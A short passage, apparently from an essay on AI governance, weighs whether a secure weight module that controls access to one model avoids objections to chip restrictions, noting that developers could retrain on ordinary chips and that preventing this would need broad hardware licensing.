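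A secure weight module raises a milder form of this objection, because it controls access to one model without restricting anyone else's chips. But the developer could still train a similar model on ordinary chips. Preventing that would require licences for a large share of the world's AI hardware, and governments would then have to agree on who could withhold them.
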